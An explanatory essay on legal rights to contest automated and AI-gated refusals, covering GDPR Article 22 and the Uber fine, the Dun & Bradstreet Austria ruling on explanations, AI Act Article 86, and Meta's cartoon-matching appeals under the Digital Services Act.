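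Article 22 gives no right to contest a decision made by a person with real influence over it, because that decision is not solely automated. If a clerk refuses someone after properly considering the gate's verdict, any right of appeal must come from the contract, consumer or employment law, or the organisation's own procedures.

### How Uber's software deactivated drivers

In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human-rights organisation, complained to the French privacy regulator, the CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 drivers (officially 171), and it added to the complaint in 2021, according to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). The Dutch regulator led the investigation because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands.

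Uber's software monitored drivers' behavior and customer ratings. It temporarily suspended some drivers flagged for suspected fraud, such as taking unnecessary detours to inflate fares or accepting trips they did not mean to complete. Low ratings could also lead to suspension, and the authority found that persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation.

The European Data Protection Board's official summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, says these events took place between 2018 and 2022. Some news reports give 2020 to 2022.

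The authority found that all three conditions were met. Deactivating an account was a decision. It was solely automated because, as the CNIL puts it, there was a "complete absence of human intervention". And it significantly affected drivers, who could not accept rides or earn money through Uber while their accounts were blocked. The authority also found that Uber had breached a separate duty by not telling drivers enough about the automated decisions.

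Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said of the deactivations, "These decisions should first have been reviewed by a human" (Xinhua, *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations*, 2026). The word "first" matters because Uber's defence relies partly on what drivers could do after they were deactivated.

### Uber's defence

Uber called the fine disproportionate. Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reports Uber's position that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it did not permanently deactivate those accounts without human review. Uber also denied ever automating permanent deactivations, which contradicts the authority's finding about low ratings. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, reports a weaker claim, that Uber no longer permanently deactivates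 anyone through automated systems alone.

This factual dispute matters less because the authority also counted temporary suspensions. A short suspension can cost a full-time driver several days' income. If Uber can show that most suspensions lasted only a few minutes, it will have a better argument that those were not significant.

Uber also says few drivers were affected, and that it deactivated 126 in Europe for low ratings in 2021. This is a legitimate point, because the number of people affected is relevant to the size of a fine under the GDPR. But the figure covers only one year and leaves out suspensions for suspected fraud. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), the authority has not published the total number of drivers affected. The fine is about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 turnover, and the maximum is 4%.

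Uber's spokesperson added that its policies include human review and a chance to dispute suspensions. Article 22 requires these safeguards when an exception applies, but they do not make an automated decision lawful without one. Because the authority found a violation, it must have concluded that no exception applied. Uber could have argued that instant suspensions were necessary to perform its contracts, especially where it suspected fraud against passengers. But the authority could have replied that Uber could have a person check before suspending any driver, or at least before suspending one for low ratings, when a few hours' delay would do little harm.

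Uber has stopped the practice and appealed. No court had made a final decision when the European Data Protection Board published its summary on 8 October 2026. The fine is good evidence of how a leading regulator reads Article 22, but the courts may disagree about the law or the amount. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis which found that close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced so far had been annulled or were being challenged.

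### Review before a decision and review on appeal

Human review can happen before a decision takes effect or after someone complains. Suppose a driver takes a longer route because the police have closed a bridge, and the software treats the detour as fraud. A reviewer who checked the map before any deactivation would keep the driver at work. A reviewer on appeal could restore the account, but by then the driver would have lost some income and had to find out how to complain.

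Reviewing every refusal before it takes effect also involves far more cases than reviewing only appeals. Suppose software refuses 1,000 people, 40 of them wrongly, and reviewers spot half of the wrongful refusals they see. If they review every case beforehand, they prevent 20 wrongful refusals. If only 100 people appeal, including 20 of the 40, reviewers do a tenth of the work and correct ten wrongful refusals, half as many.

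These figures are invented. Real reviewers might do better on appeal, because an appellant can supply evidence the software lacked, but they would do worse if people didn't know they could appeal. PPC Land reports that, in a survey by the Dutch authority, nearly two in five residents did not know they had a right to human intervention.

Human review before a decision takes effect helps a refused customer less than it would have helped the drivers. The drivers already had working accounts, which Uber could have left active during the review. A gate blocks an action that has not yet happened, so the customer has no refund until a reviewer decides, whether the shop calls the request "refused" or "under review".

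For these people, how quickly a review happens matters more than when the law requires it. The GDPR normally gives an organisation one month to respond to a request under Article 22, and up to three months in complex cases. That wait may be acceptable for a refund, but it would be too long for a passenger whose flight leaves within days.

A gate could also have prevented much of what the authority objected to at Uber. Its specification could forbid any deactivation unless a person had reviewed the case:

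Deactivate(d) → ReviewedByHuman(d)

If every deactivation had to pass through this gate, no driver could lose an account without a recorded review. However, the gate could check only that a review had been recorded, not whether the reviewer had studied the driver's route or routinely clicked "approve" without examining the case.

### The passenger and the applicant

The bereaved passenger whom the two policy checkers would refuse could meet all three conditions if the airline is subject to the GDPR. The refusal to cancel her ticket is a decision that an AI agent and a gate made without a person, using her booking, her insurance and her reason for cancelling. Article 22 is broader than the protection either checker offers because it covers the decision whichever software made it, so it would also apply if the agent had refused her without submitting the request to the gate.

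The hardest condition for her to meet is that the decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect on her. If the policy entitles an insured passenger to cancel after a death in the family, the refusal affects her rights under the contract. If it doesn't, she has lost only the price of an economy ticket, which may not be significant enough. Her right to contest the decision under Article 22 could therefore depend on whether she is right about the policy, which is the point she wants to contest. An airline could avoid this question by offering human review to every such passenger.

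If the article applies, the airline would probably claim that automated handling is necessary to perform its contracts. This argument is more persuasive for approvals, which nobody would want to delay, than for refusals, which the airline could send to staff. If a passenger says she is ill, the system is also handling health data, so the contract alone will not justify an automated decision, and the airline would generally need her explicit consent.

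People refused credit or work have a much clearer claim. The preamble to the GDPR lists as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention. Suppose a bank's agent may offer a loan only if a gate proves that repayments would stay below 35% of the applicant's average income over the past year. An applicant who moved to a better-paid job last month fails the test. The proof and the payslips are all correct, but a reviewer with the required authority could look at the new employment contract and approve the loan.

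A job applicant who is refused an interview is in a similar position. If the specification requires five years' experience and the form counts only full-time posts, ten years of half-time work might not count at all. The employer might be able to justify an automated shortlist by the number of applications, but the applicant could still ask for a person to reconsider.

If a proof gate can still block a reviewer's decision, the reviewer lacks the authority that the regulators require. Where Article 22 requires human intervention, the operator must therefore provide a way to override the gate or revise it in time to help this applicant, even if the gate's proofs are sound.

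### Refusals that Article 22 does not cover

Article 22 protects people whose personal data an organisation processes, so it does not help everyone harmed by a refusal. The household that loses power because of a blocked grid plan has no claim, because the gate may have used only voltages and forecasts and made no decision about anyone in the household. The programmer whose safe code the Linux verifier rejects has no claim either, because the verifier checks the code rather than the programmer.

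Article 22 also doesn't help people affected by a decision about someone else. If a bank's gate blocks a loan to a company and the company then dismisses an employee, the employee cannot use Article 22 to contest the refusal. The company generally can't either, because the GDPR protects only living people.

However, a person can be protected without having made the request. If a doctor asks a hospital's AI system to order a drug and the gate refuses based on the patient's record, the decision is about the patient, who may then have a claim even though only the doctor saw the refusal.

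The table applies the article to these examples, assuming that nobody reviewed the refusal beforehand.

| Refusal | Personal data | Effect | Does Article 22 apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop refund of $450 | Customer's order history | Minor for most people, unless they had a legal right to the money | Doubtful |
| Airline cancellation | Booking, insurance and reason | Depends on the contract and the price | Arguable |
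| Loan or job interview | Income or work history | Significant | Yes |
| Drug ordered by a doctor | Patient's health record | Significant | Yes, for the patient |
| Electricity dispatch plan | None | Possibly severe for households | No |

An organisation can also stay outside the article by using software only to select cases for people to decide. In advice on a bill, the Dutch data-protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024) accepted that public bodies need no specific law to select cases by automated risk assessment if a person then makes a meaningful assessment. It also required them to investigate the risk of discrimination beforehand and reassess it periodically. A gate could work the same way, clearing compliant requests and sending the rest to staff.

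### The British, Californian and Colorado approaches

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since February 2026. They define a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. Most such decisions are now allowed even if none of the three EU exceptions applies. The main restrictions apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

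In return, an organisation that makes a significant automated decision must tell the person about it, let them make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. Ministers may also specify by regulation what counts as meaningful human involvement. A British bank could let a gate refuse a loan at once, provided that a person would reconsider the refusal on request. Deactivations like Uber's might also be lawful under these articles if drivers had received all the safeguards. British law therefore relies much more on appeals, and on people knowing that they can make them.

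California's SB 947, a 2026 bill about automated systems at work, is closer to the Dutch authority's position. As introduced, it would bar employers from relying solely on such a system to discipline or dismiss workers, so a person would have to look into the matter before a worker lost a job. The bill covers only employment, so it would not help a borrower or an airline passenger.

Colorado's artificial intelligence act, as signed in May 2024, covers more kinds of decision, including those about loans, jobs, housing, insurance and health care. Legislators have revisited it since. Unlike Article 22, the original text applies when an AI system is a "substantial factor" in a decision, so an organisation cannot avoid it simply by having a person make the final choice. A person affected by an adverse decision may correct wrong data and appeal, with human review "if technically feasible".

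Under that last condition, a company that had built a proof-gated system without an override might claim that human review was not technically feasible, even though it had created the obstacle itself. A better rule would require the company to make review feasible before using the system. According to PPC Land, Kenya's regulator adopted something closer to this in 2026, requiring a way to take contested decisions to a person with the authority to reverse them.

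### The proposal to amend Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. It would replace the right not to be subject to an automated decision with a list of conditions under which organisations may make one. The text was still a proposal when the Dutch authority announced its fine in August 2026.

The proposal's biggest practical change concerns decisions necessary for a contract. The existing guidelines treat a person's ability to do the job as a reason to doubt that automation is necessary. As PPC Land describes the proposal, having a person available would not prevent an organisation from deciding by automated means alone.

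PPC Land concludes that this would have changed the analysis of Uber's case. It would have weakened the argument that Uber could have asked a person to check first. Uber would still have needed to show that the decision itself was necessary for its contract with the driver, and the proposal would not have excused its failure to inform drivers. For a bank or an airline with a gate, the change would make automated refusals easier to justify, so customers would depend more on a good review afterwards.

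### Do human reviewers correct anything?

Both kinds of review assume that a person will notice when the software is wrong. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a draft guide issued for consultation by the Dutch authority Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, gives several reasons to doubt this. People tend to trust a computer's output too readily, a habit known as automation bias. In a British study, London police officers trusted live facial recognition about three times as often as was justified. Other research found that people are more likely to judge something a risk when they see an algorithm's risk score.

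Working conditions can make this worse. The draft cites Ben Wagner's research on content moderators at a large social network who had only a few seconds for each item. Wagner concluded that their presence suggested human control where there was very little. People can also make the opposite mistake and distrust an algorithm that is more accurate than they are. Human review may then replace good decisions with biased ones.

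None of these findings comes from people reviewing a proof-gated refusal, who might do better or worse than the reviewers studied. They may be less willing to doubt a message that the system has proved a request non-compliant than a risk score of 0.8. But a good denial record gives them something definite to check. The Dutch authority considers meaningful intervention generally easier to organise for simple rule-based algorithms than for machine learning.

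Its criteria address many of the known problems by requiring that a reviewer have enough time, a general understanding of the algorithm, access to information the algorithm did not use, and freedom to overrule the algorithm without fear of punishment. In one of the authority's examples, a manager sees at once that an alert about poor performance concerns the wrong employee, but no one has ever told them how to correct the system. In another, an algorithm draws the wrong conclusion from an address field that is empty because the person's address is protected. A gate could make the same mistake if it treated a missing fact as a failed condition.

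The draft also recognises that developers make choices when they turn a policy into code, and that a reviewer can restore an exception they left out. For the loan applicant with a new job, this is the most useful thing a reviewer could do. The reviewer needs the bank's actual lending policy as well as the gate's explanation, because a reviewer who reads only the formal rule will always reach the same decision as the gate.

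Some of the suggested remedies are easy to test. Reviewers can make their own decision before seeing the algorithm's, which reduces its influence. An organisation can also mix in cases the software did not flag, so that reviewers cannot assume every file contains a problem. For a gate, that would mean including some requests it had allowed. A bank could also add refusals it knew to be wrong and count how many the reviewers caught.

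That would be better evidence than the proportion of appeals that succeed, because a low success rate may mean either that the gate is accurate or that the reviewers defer to it. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens published its final guidance in July 2025 (*Better decision-making with AI*, 2025), but a reviewer with all the time and authority it recommends can still miss the error.

Deference by reviewers also creates legal risk. If a bank's reviewers approved every refusal without any real influence on the decision, the bank would be in much the same position as Uber. Each decision would have a person's name on it, but the bank would not have prepared a legal exception to justify it.

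## What reasons a refused person is owed: the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case

A refused person needs to know the reasons for the decision so they can point out mistakes that a reviewer might otherwise miss. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU decided what an organisation must explain when Article 22 applies. The case began with the refusal of a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month. It did not involve a proof gate, but the same standard would apply to a gate that refused someone a loan or a job.

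### The customer with a very good score

The customer, known as CK, wanted to take out or extend the contract. The phone company refused because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit agency, had found that she was not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data-protection authority ordered the agency to give CK meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to disclose anything more.

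Dun & Bradstreet had so far told CK a score and said that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". This information suggested that she had very good credit, so it could not explain why she had been refused.

In October 2019 a federal court ruled that the agency had broken the GDPR. CK asked Vienna's city council to enforce the ruling. The council decided that the agency had already done enough, although it had told her nothing new. CK sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court asked an expert what the agency owed her. The expert listed four items:

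- the personal data used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value the agency had given her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted a list of scores that the agency had calculated in the same way during the six months before and after CK's, which would have let her check whether the agency's account was true. In 2022 the Vienna court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required such disclosure.

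### Why a formula is not an explanation

The CJEU held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, because its main purpose was to let her express her view and contest the decision.

A complex formula does not meet that standard, even if it is complete and correct, because most people could not tell from it what to dispute. A detailed description of every step also fails, since the reader would have to find the few steps that mattered. The court added that an organisation must explain even a complicated system.

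The Court of Justice suggested that the Vienna court might accept a simpler explanation, which would tell CK how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. She could also check the data for errors under a separate part of her right of access. If the agency's real assessment differed from the score it had reported to her, the agency had to explain the difference.

The CJEU ruled that an organisation that considers some of the information a trade secret must give it to the data-protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The same applies to other people's data, such as the scores on the expert's list. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the CJEU ruled that a country cannot decide in advance, for every case, how to balance access against secrecy.

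The Vienna court still had to apply the CJEU's ruling to CK. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the ruling also binds other national courts that face a similar issue. The Austrian data-protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the financial services trade association to make its members aware of the right.

### Testing a formal derivation

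Consider again the bank whose gate allows a loan only if repayments would stay below 35% of the applicant's average income over the past year. Suppose the applicant earned €2,000 a month for eleven months and €3,000 last month in a new job. Repayments would be €800 a month. The gate's reasoning is short:

Average income = (11 × €2,000 + €3,000) ÷ 12 = €2,083

€800 ÷ €2,083 = 38.4%, which is above the limit

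This derivation improves on Dun & Bradstreet's account because it describes the calculation that actually produced the refusal, and a reviewer can rerun it. The rule is also simple enough to state in a sentence. A proof thousands of lines long would be hard to follow, as a complex formula is.

But the bank's denial record might contain only the name of the failed rule, the policy version and two numbers, 800 and 2,083. That isn't enough for most applicants. The legal scholar Margot Kaminski, quoted in BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from a European consumer group, argues that what people need to see depends on the right they want to use: "If one has a right to correction, one needs to see errors." Each ground of challenge therefore needs something different from the bank:

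| Possible error | What the record contains | What the bank should add |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | An average income of €2,083 | The twelve monthly amounts, their source and how to correct them |
| World model | Nothing | That the bank uses past income to predict future income |
| Specification | The failed rule's name and version | The rule in words, beside the lending policy it implements |
| Proof search | The refusal | Whether the limit was exceeded or the checker ran out of time |
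| Underlying rule | The 35% limit | Who can make an exception and how to ask |

The judgment clearly supports giving the applicant the facts and the rule in words. Whether it entitles the applicant to the written lending policy is less clear, because the gate applied only the formal version. But without the written policy, the applicant can't tell whether the formal version translates it correctly.

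The gate can easily produce the kind of explanation the CJEU suggested. The applicant would pass with repayments of €729, or with the same €800 repayments after three more months in the new job. Both statements are exact and useful, but they explain only how to satisfy the rule, not how to contest it. The bank should therefore also mention that a reviewer can consider the new employment contract.

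### The exact record and the plain-language version

A person or program has to put the record into ordinary sentences, and a proof about the gate does not cover that step. For example, the bank's AI agent might write, "Your income is too low for this loan." This omits that the bank averaged income over a year, a detail that would prompt the applicant to send the new contract.

The bank could have staff write and approve one sentence for each rule, with blanks that software fills in from the record. This would be manageable for a short policy like LeanGuard's airline rules, but much harder for a specification with thousands of rules. A language model could write the sentences instead, and a second model could translate each one back into logic to be compared with the failed rule. This check would probably catch the missing average, although both models could make the same mistake.

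Whichever method it uses, the bank should also send the exact record and make clear that only the record shows what the gate did. If the sentence it sends conflicts with the record, the CJEU's treatment of CK's score suggests that the bank would have to explain why. It would also be fair to extend the deadline for an applicant who relied on the wrong sentence.

### Do explanations help people find errors?

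BEUC calls explanations the minimum that consumers need to detect mistakes. That is plausible, but its paper makes a legal and political argument and includes no empirical tests.

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* found that explanations had limited benefit, but the finding concerns methods mostly used on statistical models. If such a method shows that an applicant's address lowered a score, the applicant still has no standard for deciding how much an address should count. With an explicit rule, the applicant can compare the rule's 35% limit and one-year average with the bank's policy. The finding may therefore be too pessimistic for a proof-gated system, at least where the error is in the facts or the translation of the policy.

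Other evidence leaves the question open. LeanGuard's records and hints helped AI agents satisfy the rules, which is different from helping a person show that a rule is wrong. Researchers who knew the expected answers made the corrections to ArgEval, the treatment-recommendation system. Yurrita and colleagues studied members of the public, but measured how fair a process seemed.

A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could give people a mix of correct and wrongful refusals, showing some participants only the verdict, others the exact record, and others the record with a plain-language version. They would count the errors people found and the correct refusals they disputed. They would need both counts because a persuasive explanation might make people less likely to dispute any refusal, including a wrongful one.

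### Whom Article 86 covers

*Article 86* of the EU's AI Act contains another right to an explanation. A person can ask an organisation using certain high-risk AI systems for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

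Article 86 covers systems listed in Annex III of the act, except those for critical infrastructure. The list includes systems for hiring and for assessing people's creditworthiness, so the refused job applicant and borrower could qualify. Shop refunds and airline cancellations are not on the list. The household that loses power is excluded because electricity supply counts as critical infrastructure. A gate inside a medical device may be high-risk under Annex I, which deals with product safety, but Article 86 doesn't cover systems that are high-risk only under that annex.

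Article 86's main advantage over the GDPR is that it also covers decisions that are not solely automated. If a clerk refuses a loan on the basis of the gate's verdict, Article 22 of the GDPR may not apply, but Article 86 could. Article 86 applies only where no other EU law already provides the same right. BEUC argues that the standard from CK's case should apply to both rights because their wording is so similar. This is reasonable, but the CJEU was interpreting only the GDPR.

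The argument that a bank's gate is too simple to be high-risk looks weak, because a gate that can block a loan has a large influence on the outcome. *AI Act* (Kowalski, 2026) describes an exemption for systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform only a "narrow procedural task". Providers assess for themselves whether they qualify. Using explicit rules does not automatically keep a gate out of the high-risk category either, since the 2026 amendments, published on EUR-Lex, include symbolic AI and expert systems in a list of technologies that high-risk systems may use.

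Article 86 is also seriously limited because it gives people a right to an explanation but not to a review of the decision. The act separately lets people complain to a market surveillance authority about breaches of the act. A borrower whose refusal is lawful but mistaken would still need a way to appeal under the bank's own procedures or another law.

### When Article 86 applies

In a consumer manual written before the amendments, Austria's Sozialministerium (2025) said Article 86 would apply from 2 August 2026. The amendments delayed the main high-risk rules for Annex III systems until 2 December 2027 but did not change Article 86. The law firm A&O Shearman's guide *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that provisions that were not delayed apply from 2 August 2026.

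Article 86 has therefore formally applied since August 2026, but its practical effect is doubtful. It covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those delayed. A bank could argue that nobody can use the right until December 2027. An applicant could reply that Annex III already lists the high-risk systems and that legislators could have delayed Article 86 too.

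Another provision, in the text on EUR-Lex, could limit the right for longer. It applies the act to high-risk systems already in use before the relevant date only if their design later changes significantly. On a literal reading, a bank that put its system into service before December 2027 and did not change the design might never owe an explanation under Article 86. If a large specification revision counted as a significant change, the bank would also have a reason to avoid correcting its rules. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their systems' designs change.

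People may also not know that a high-risk system is being used on them, and so have no reason to request an explanation. The operator's duty to tell them has a grace period, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force*.

### Reasons that help people cheat

Operators reasonably worry that detailed reasons will teach people how to get round a gate. How serious this is depends on what people can change. If the borrower learns about the 35% limit and asks for a smaller loan, the rule has worked as intended. If an airline worries that passengers will invent illnesses, it can ask for a doctor's letter without hiding the rule from everyone else.

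Secrecy is easier to defend in fraud detection. If Uber told drivers exactly how long a detour must be before its software flags it, a dishonest driver could stay just below the limit. Uber could instead disclose the trip, the route it recorded and the general reason for its suspicion. An honest driver could then explain, for example, that the police had closed a bridge. This partial disclosure works well for correcting factual errors, but it would not let the driver tell whether the software had applied the wrong limit.

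Hiding a fixed limit may not achieve much. Suppose the bank gives instant online decisions on repayments of up to €1,600 a month. Someone could find the limit to the nearest euro in about eleven attempts by halving the remaining range each time. The bank could restrict repeated applications, but a determined cheat is still more likely to find the limit than an honest applicant who applies once.

If part of a rule must stay secret, the operator can show it to an independent reviewer, as the CJEU required for alleged trade secrets. This would suit a proof-gated system because the reviewer could rerun the decision and compare the hidden rule with the written policy. Not every rule that people could exploit is a trade secret. Under the EU definition, the information must be secret, have commercial value because it is secret, and be subject to reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a refund limit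 printed on a shop's website would not qualify.

An independent reviewer also has to be quick enough to be useful. CK won her ruling in October 2019, and more than five years later the courts were still deciding what the agency had to tell her about a €10 phone contract. A bank that wants to keep part of its specification secret should appoint an outside reviewer before it refuses anyone and give the reviewer a deadline of days or weeks.

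## Appeals that succeeded without changing the rule: the Colombian police cartoon

Even a quick and independent reviewer may correct only the case in front of them. Facebook users won 210 appeals against the removal of one cartoon, but the image stayed on the list that Facebook's software used to find and delete it. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) explains how this happened. Facebook's owner, Meta, set up the Board as an outside body to review its content decisions. Meta's software resembled a proof gate in one respect, because a single wrong entry produced the same wrong verdict every time, though the software was not proof-gated.

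### How a matching bank works

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a user in Colombia posted a cartoon as a comment. It imitated the crest of the national police and showed three officers beating someone on the ground. Sixteen months later, Meta's software deleted it. Three people had viewed the comment by then, and nobody had reported it.

The image matched an entry in a Media Matching Service bank, a store of pictures that Meta wants its software to recognise. A bank works in four steps:

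1. A human reviewer identifies a picture that seems to break a rule. Under the policy on dangerous organisations, two reviewers must agree before the picture goes into the bank.
2. The system converts the picture into a hash, a string of data that represents it, and stores the hash in a bank for a particular policy. This one was for criminal organisations.
3. The system looks for matching pictures among new uploads or, if Meta chooses, among existing posts.
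4. When it finds a match, it does whatever Meta has set that bank to do, such as deleting the post, adding a warning screen or ignoring the picture.

In a public comment on the case, the Center for Democracy & Technology (2022) inferred that the bank held hashes to match content people had already identified, rather than to find new examples. The software therefore did not judge what the cartoon meant. It matched the picture correctly, but the cartoon should not have been in the bank, because Meta's policies did not forbid it. The equivalent mistake in a gate would be an error in the specification.

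### Why 210 reversals left the entry in place

Users appealed against 215 removals of the image and won 210 times (98%). The user whose case reached the Board had lost their appeal. During that appeal, Meta dropped the claim about criminal organisations and decided instead that the cartoon broke its rules on inciting violence. It later admitted that both reasons were wrong. A gate operator that changes its reason for a refusal during an appeal should give the person a chance to answer the new one.

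Each successful appeal restored one user's post, but removing the picture's hash from Meta's bank was a separate job. Meta had a system that alerted its engineers when users won many appeals over the same banked picture. The alert went off at about the time the software deleted this user's comment, but Meta had still not reviewed the banked picture a month later, when the Oversight Board raised the case. The Board could not tell whether the engineers had passed the alert to anyone responsible for reviewing the picture.

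After the Board took the case, Meta restored the comment and reversed all the other removals, along with any penalties on the users' accounts. People who had never appealed got their posts back because one user had persisted. The Board's charter also requires Meta to consider whether it can apply a ruling to identical content in a similar context. After a successful appeal, the operator of a gate could likewise search its denial records for everyone else refused under the same rule.

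### What the Board recommended and what Meta did

The Board made three non-binding recommendations to Meta. The table compares them with Meta's reply in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in June 2023.

| Recommendation | Meta's reply |
|---|---|
| Reassess banked content when users often appeal and often win | Accepted in part, with changes introduced bank by bank |
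| Limit the time between flagging a wrong entry and removing it | Limits to differ between banks; some established banks already pull out content with many appeals within 48 hours |
| Publish the rate of wrong entries for each policy | Declined |

Some of Meta's teams were adopting an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses a group of matching pictures after a small number of successful appeals, provided that a large enough share of appeals succeed. Meta did not give the thresholds in its reply. Suppose the breaker tripped after five successful appeals if at least half of all appeals had succeeded. The cartoon would probably have tripped it by the fifth or sixth appeal, and Meta could have restored the other copies without waiting for about 200 more people to appeal.

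Meta also moves wrongly banked pictures into "ignore" banks so that its software won't remove them again. In the terms of Pérez-Acle's admission theorem, this adds them to the set that the gate must admit.

A shop could use a circuit breaker for its 90-day refund rule, since at worst it would pay some refunds it didn't owe. An electricity company could not safely suspend a limit on its grid controller just because a few complaints had succeeded, but it could send each new refusal under that limit to an engineer while someone examined the rule. Deleting a hash is also much easier than repairing a formal rule, because the repair may change the verdict on thousands of different requests.

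Meta declined to publish error rates because matching is only one part of its enforcement, and later steps may correct earlier errors. That is a fair reason not to treat a bank's error rate as the whole platform's, but Meta could publish both. In the cartoon case, the later steps restored individual posts but left the faulty entry in use.

### The appeal rules in the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act, which took full effect in February 2024, gives users of online platforms a legal right to appeal. Three of its articles describe the appeal process.

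Article 17 requires a hosting service to explain why it has removed someone's content or restricted their account. The explanation must give the facts the service relied on, the law or term of service that the content allegedly broke, and the ways to challenge the decision. It must also say whether the service used automated means. A user whose cartoon had matched an image in a bank would learn that software was involved, but the article doesn't require the platform to mention that 210 other people had already won appeals over the same cartoon.

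Article 20 requires all but the smallest platforms to accept complaints electronically, free of charge, for at least six months after a decision. Someone who reported a post can also complain if the platform left it up. When a complaint gives sufficient grounds, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform may not fully automate them.

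Article 22 of the GDPR restricts the original automated decision, whereas the Digital Services Act lets software remove a post at once and requires human involvement only if somebody complains. A platform that used a proof gate to decide what users could post could therefore block a post automatically, but it could not answer a complaint just by running the gate again.

Article 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets users take a dispute with a platform to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The body normally has 90 days to decide, its decision does not bind the platform, and the user can still go to court. According to Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*, eleven such bodies were operating in September 2026. All were free to users, and the platforms paid the fees regardless of who won.

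None of the three articles requires a platform to correct the rule or bank entry that led to a successful complaint. Meta could have granted all 215 appeals over the cartoon and complied with Article 20 each time while still deleting new copies.

The act would not help the shop's customer, because refusing a refund does not restrict anyone's content or account. The act also gives people no general right to appeal when an AI system refuses a request. Peers (2026) reports in *Digital Services Act* that the European Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026, but Articles 20 and 21 apply to online platforms, which the act treats separately from search engines.

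### How often users win

The published reversal rates count different things, so the denominators matter.

| Procedure | Period | Cases counted | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints to platforms | First two years of the act | 165 million appealed decisions | 30% |
| Complaints to very large platforms | Second half of 2025 | 45.3 million decided complaints | 39.1%, fully or partly |
| Out-of-court bodies | First half of 2025 | Closed cases among more than 1,800 disputes | 52% |
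| Appeals Centre Europe | April 2025 to March 2026 | 2,907 decisions after seeing the content | 59% |
| Appeals Centre Europe | October 2025 to September 2026 | Nearly 5,000 decisions after seeing the content | 74% |

The two-year total and the early out-of-court figures come from the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard adds up the platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025 and notes that TikTok, Meta and Google dominate the total.

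Appeals Centre Europe, a certified body in Dublin, supplies the most detail. Its *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026) records more than 24,000 disputes, of which 12,400 were eligible. The centre decided 10,285 of them, but the platforms supplied the disputed content in only 2,907. In the other 7,378, the centre found for the user by default. Counting those defaults as wins would raise the users' success rate from 59% to 88%, although nobody examined whether the platforms were right in those cases.

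Defaults are most common when a platform has suspended an account. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes of this kind but saw the relevant content in fewer than 150. Some platforms said they could not find the content, and others sent only the short description on the user's profile. An outside reviewer of a gate's refusals would have the same difficulty if the operator withheld the denial record.

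The 59% also combines two kinds of complaint. Some were about content a platform had removed, which is the closest equivalent of a gate refusing an action. The centre reversed 52% of nearly 600 such decisions. The others were about reported posts that a platform had left up, and the centre disagreed with the platform in 63% of more than 2,100 decisions.

The latest figures show the same combination. According to EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026), the centre received 43,000 disputes in the year to September 2026, initially judged more than 19,600 eligible, and reviewed the content in nearly 5,000. It found that platforms had wrongly left up 86% of more than 1,000 reported scams. The scam cases explain only part of the rise in the overall rate to 74%, since the rate for the other cases is about 71%. The rise does not show that platforms were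 making more mistakes, because the mix of people and complaints may have changed.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Consider two gates that each refuse 10,000 requests. The figures are invented, and the reviewers decide every appeal correctly.

| | Gate A | Gate B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals | 200 | 2,000 |
| Wrongly refused people who appeal | 100 | 100 |
| Correctly refused people who appeal | 100 | 100 |
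| Reversal rate among appeals | 50% | 50% |
| Error rate among all refusals | 2% | 20% |

Gate B wrongly refused ten times as many people as Gate A, but both gates received the same number of appeals from them. Half of those wrongly refused at Gate A appealed, compared with one in twenty at Gate B, perhaps because Gate B's operator hid the appeal form.

In general, let e be the share of refusals that are wrongful, a the share of wrongly refused people who appeal, and b the share of correctly refused people who appeal. The reversal rate is then

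R = ea ÷ (ea + (1 − e)b).

To work out e, an operator needs to know R and also a and b, or at least their ratio. It can't learn a, b or the ratio from the appeals alone. Reviewers' mistakes complicate the calculation further.

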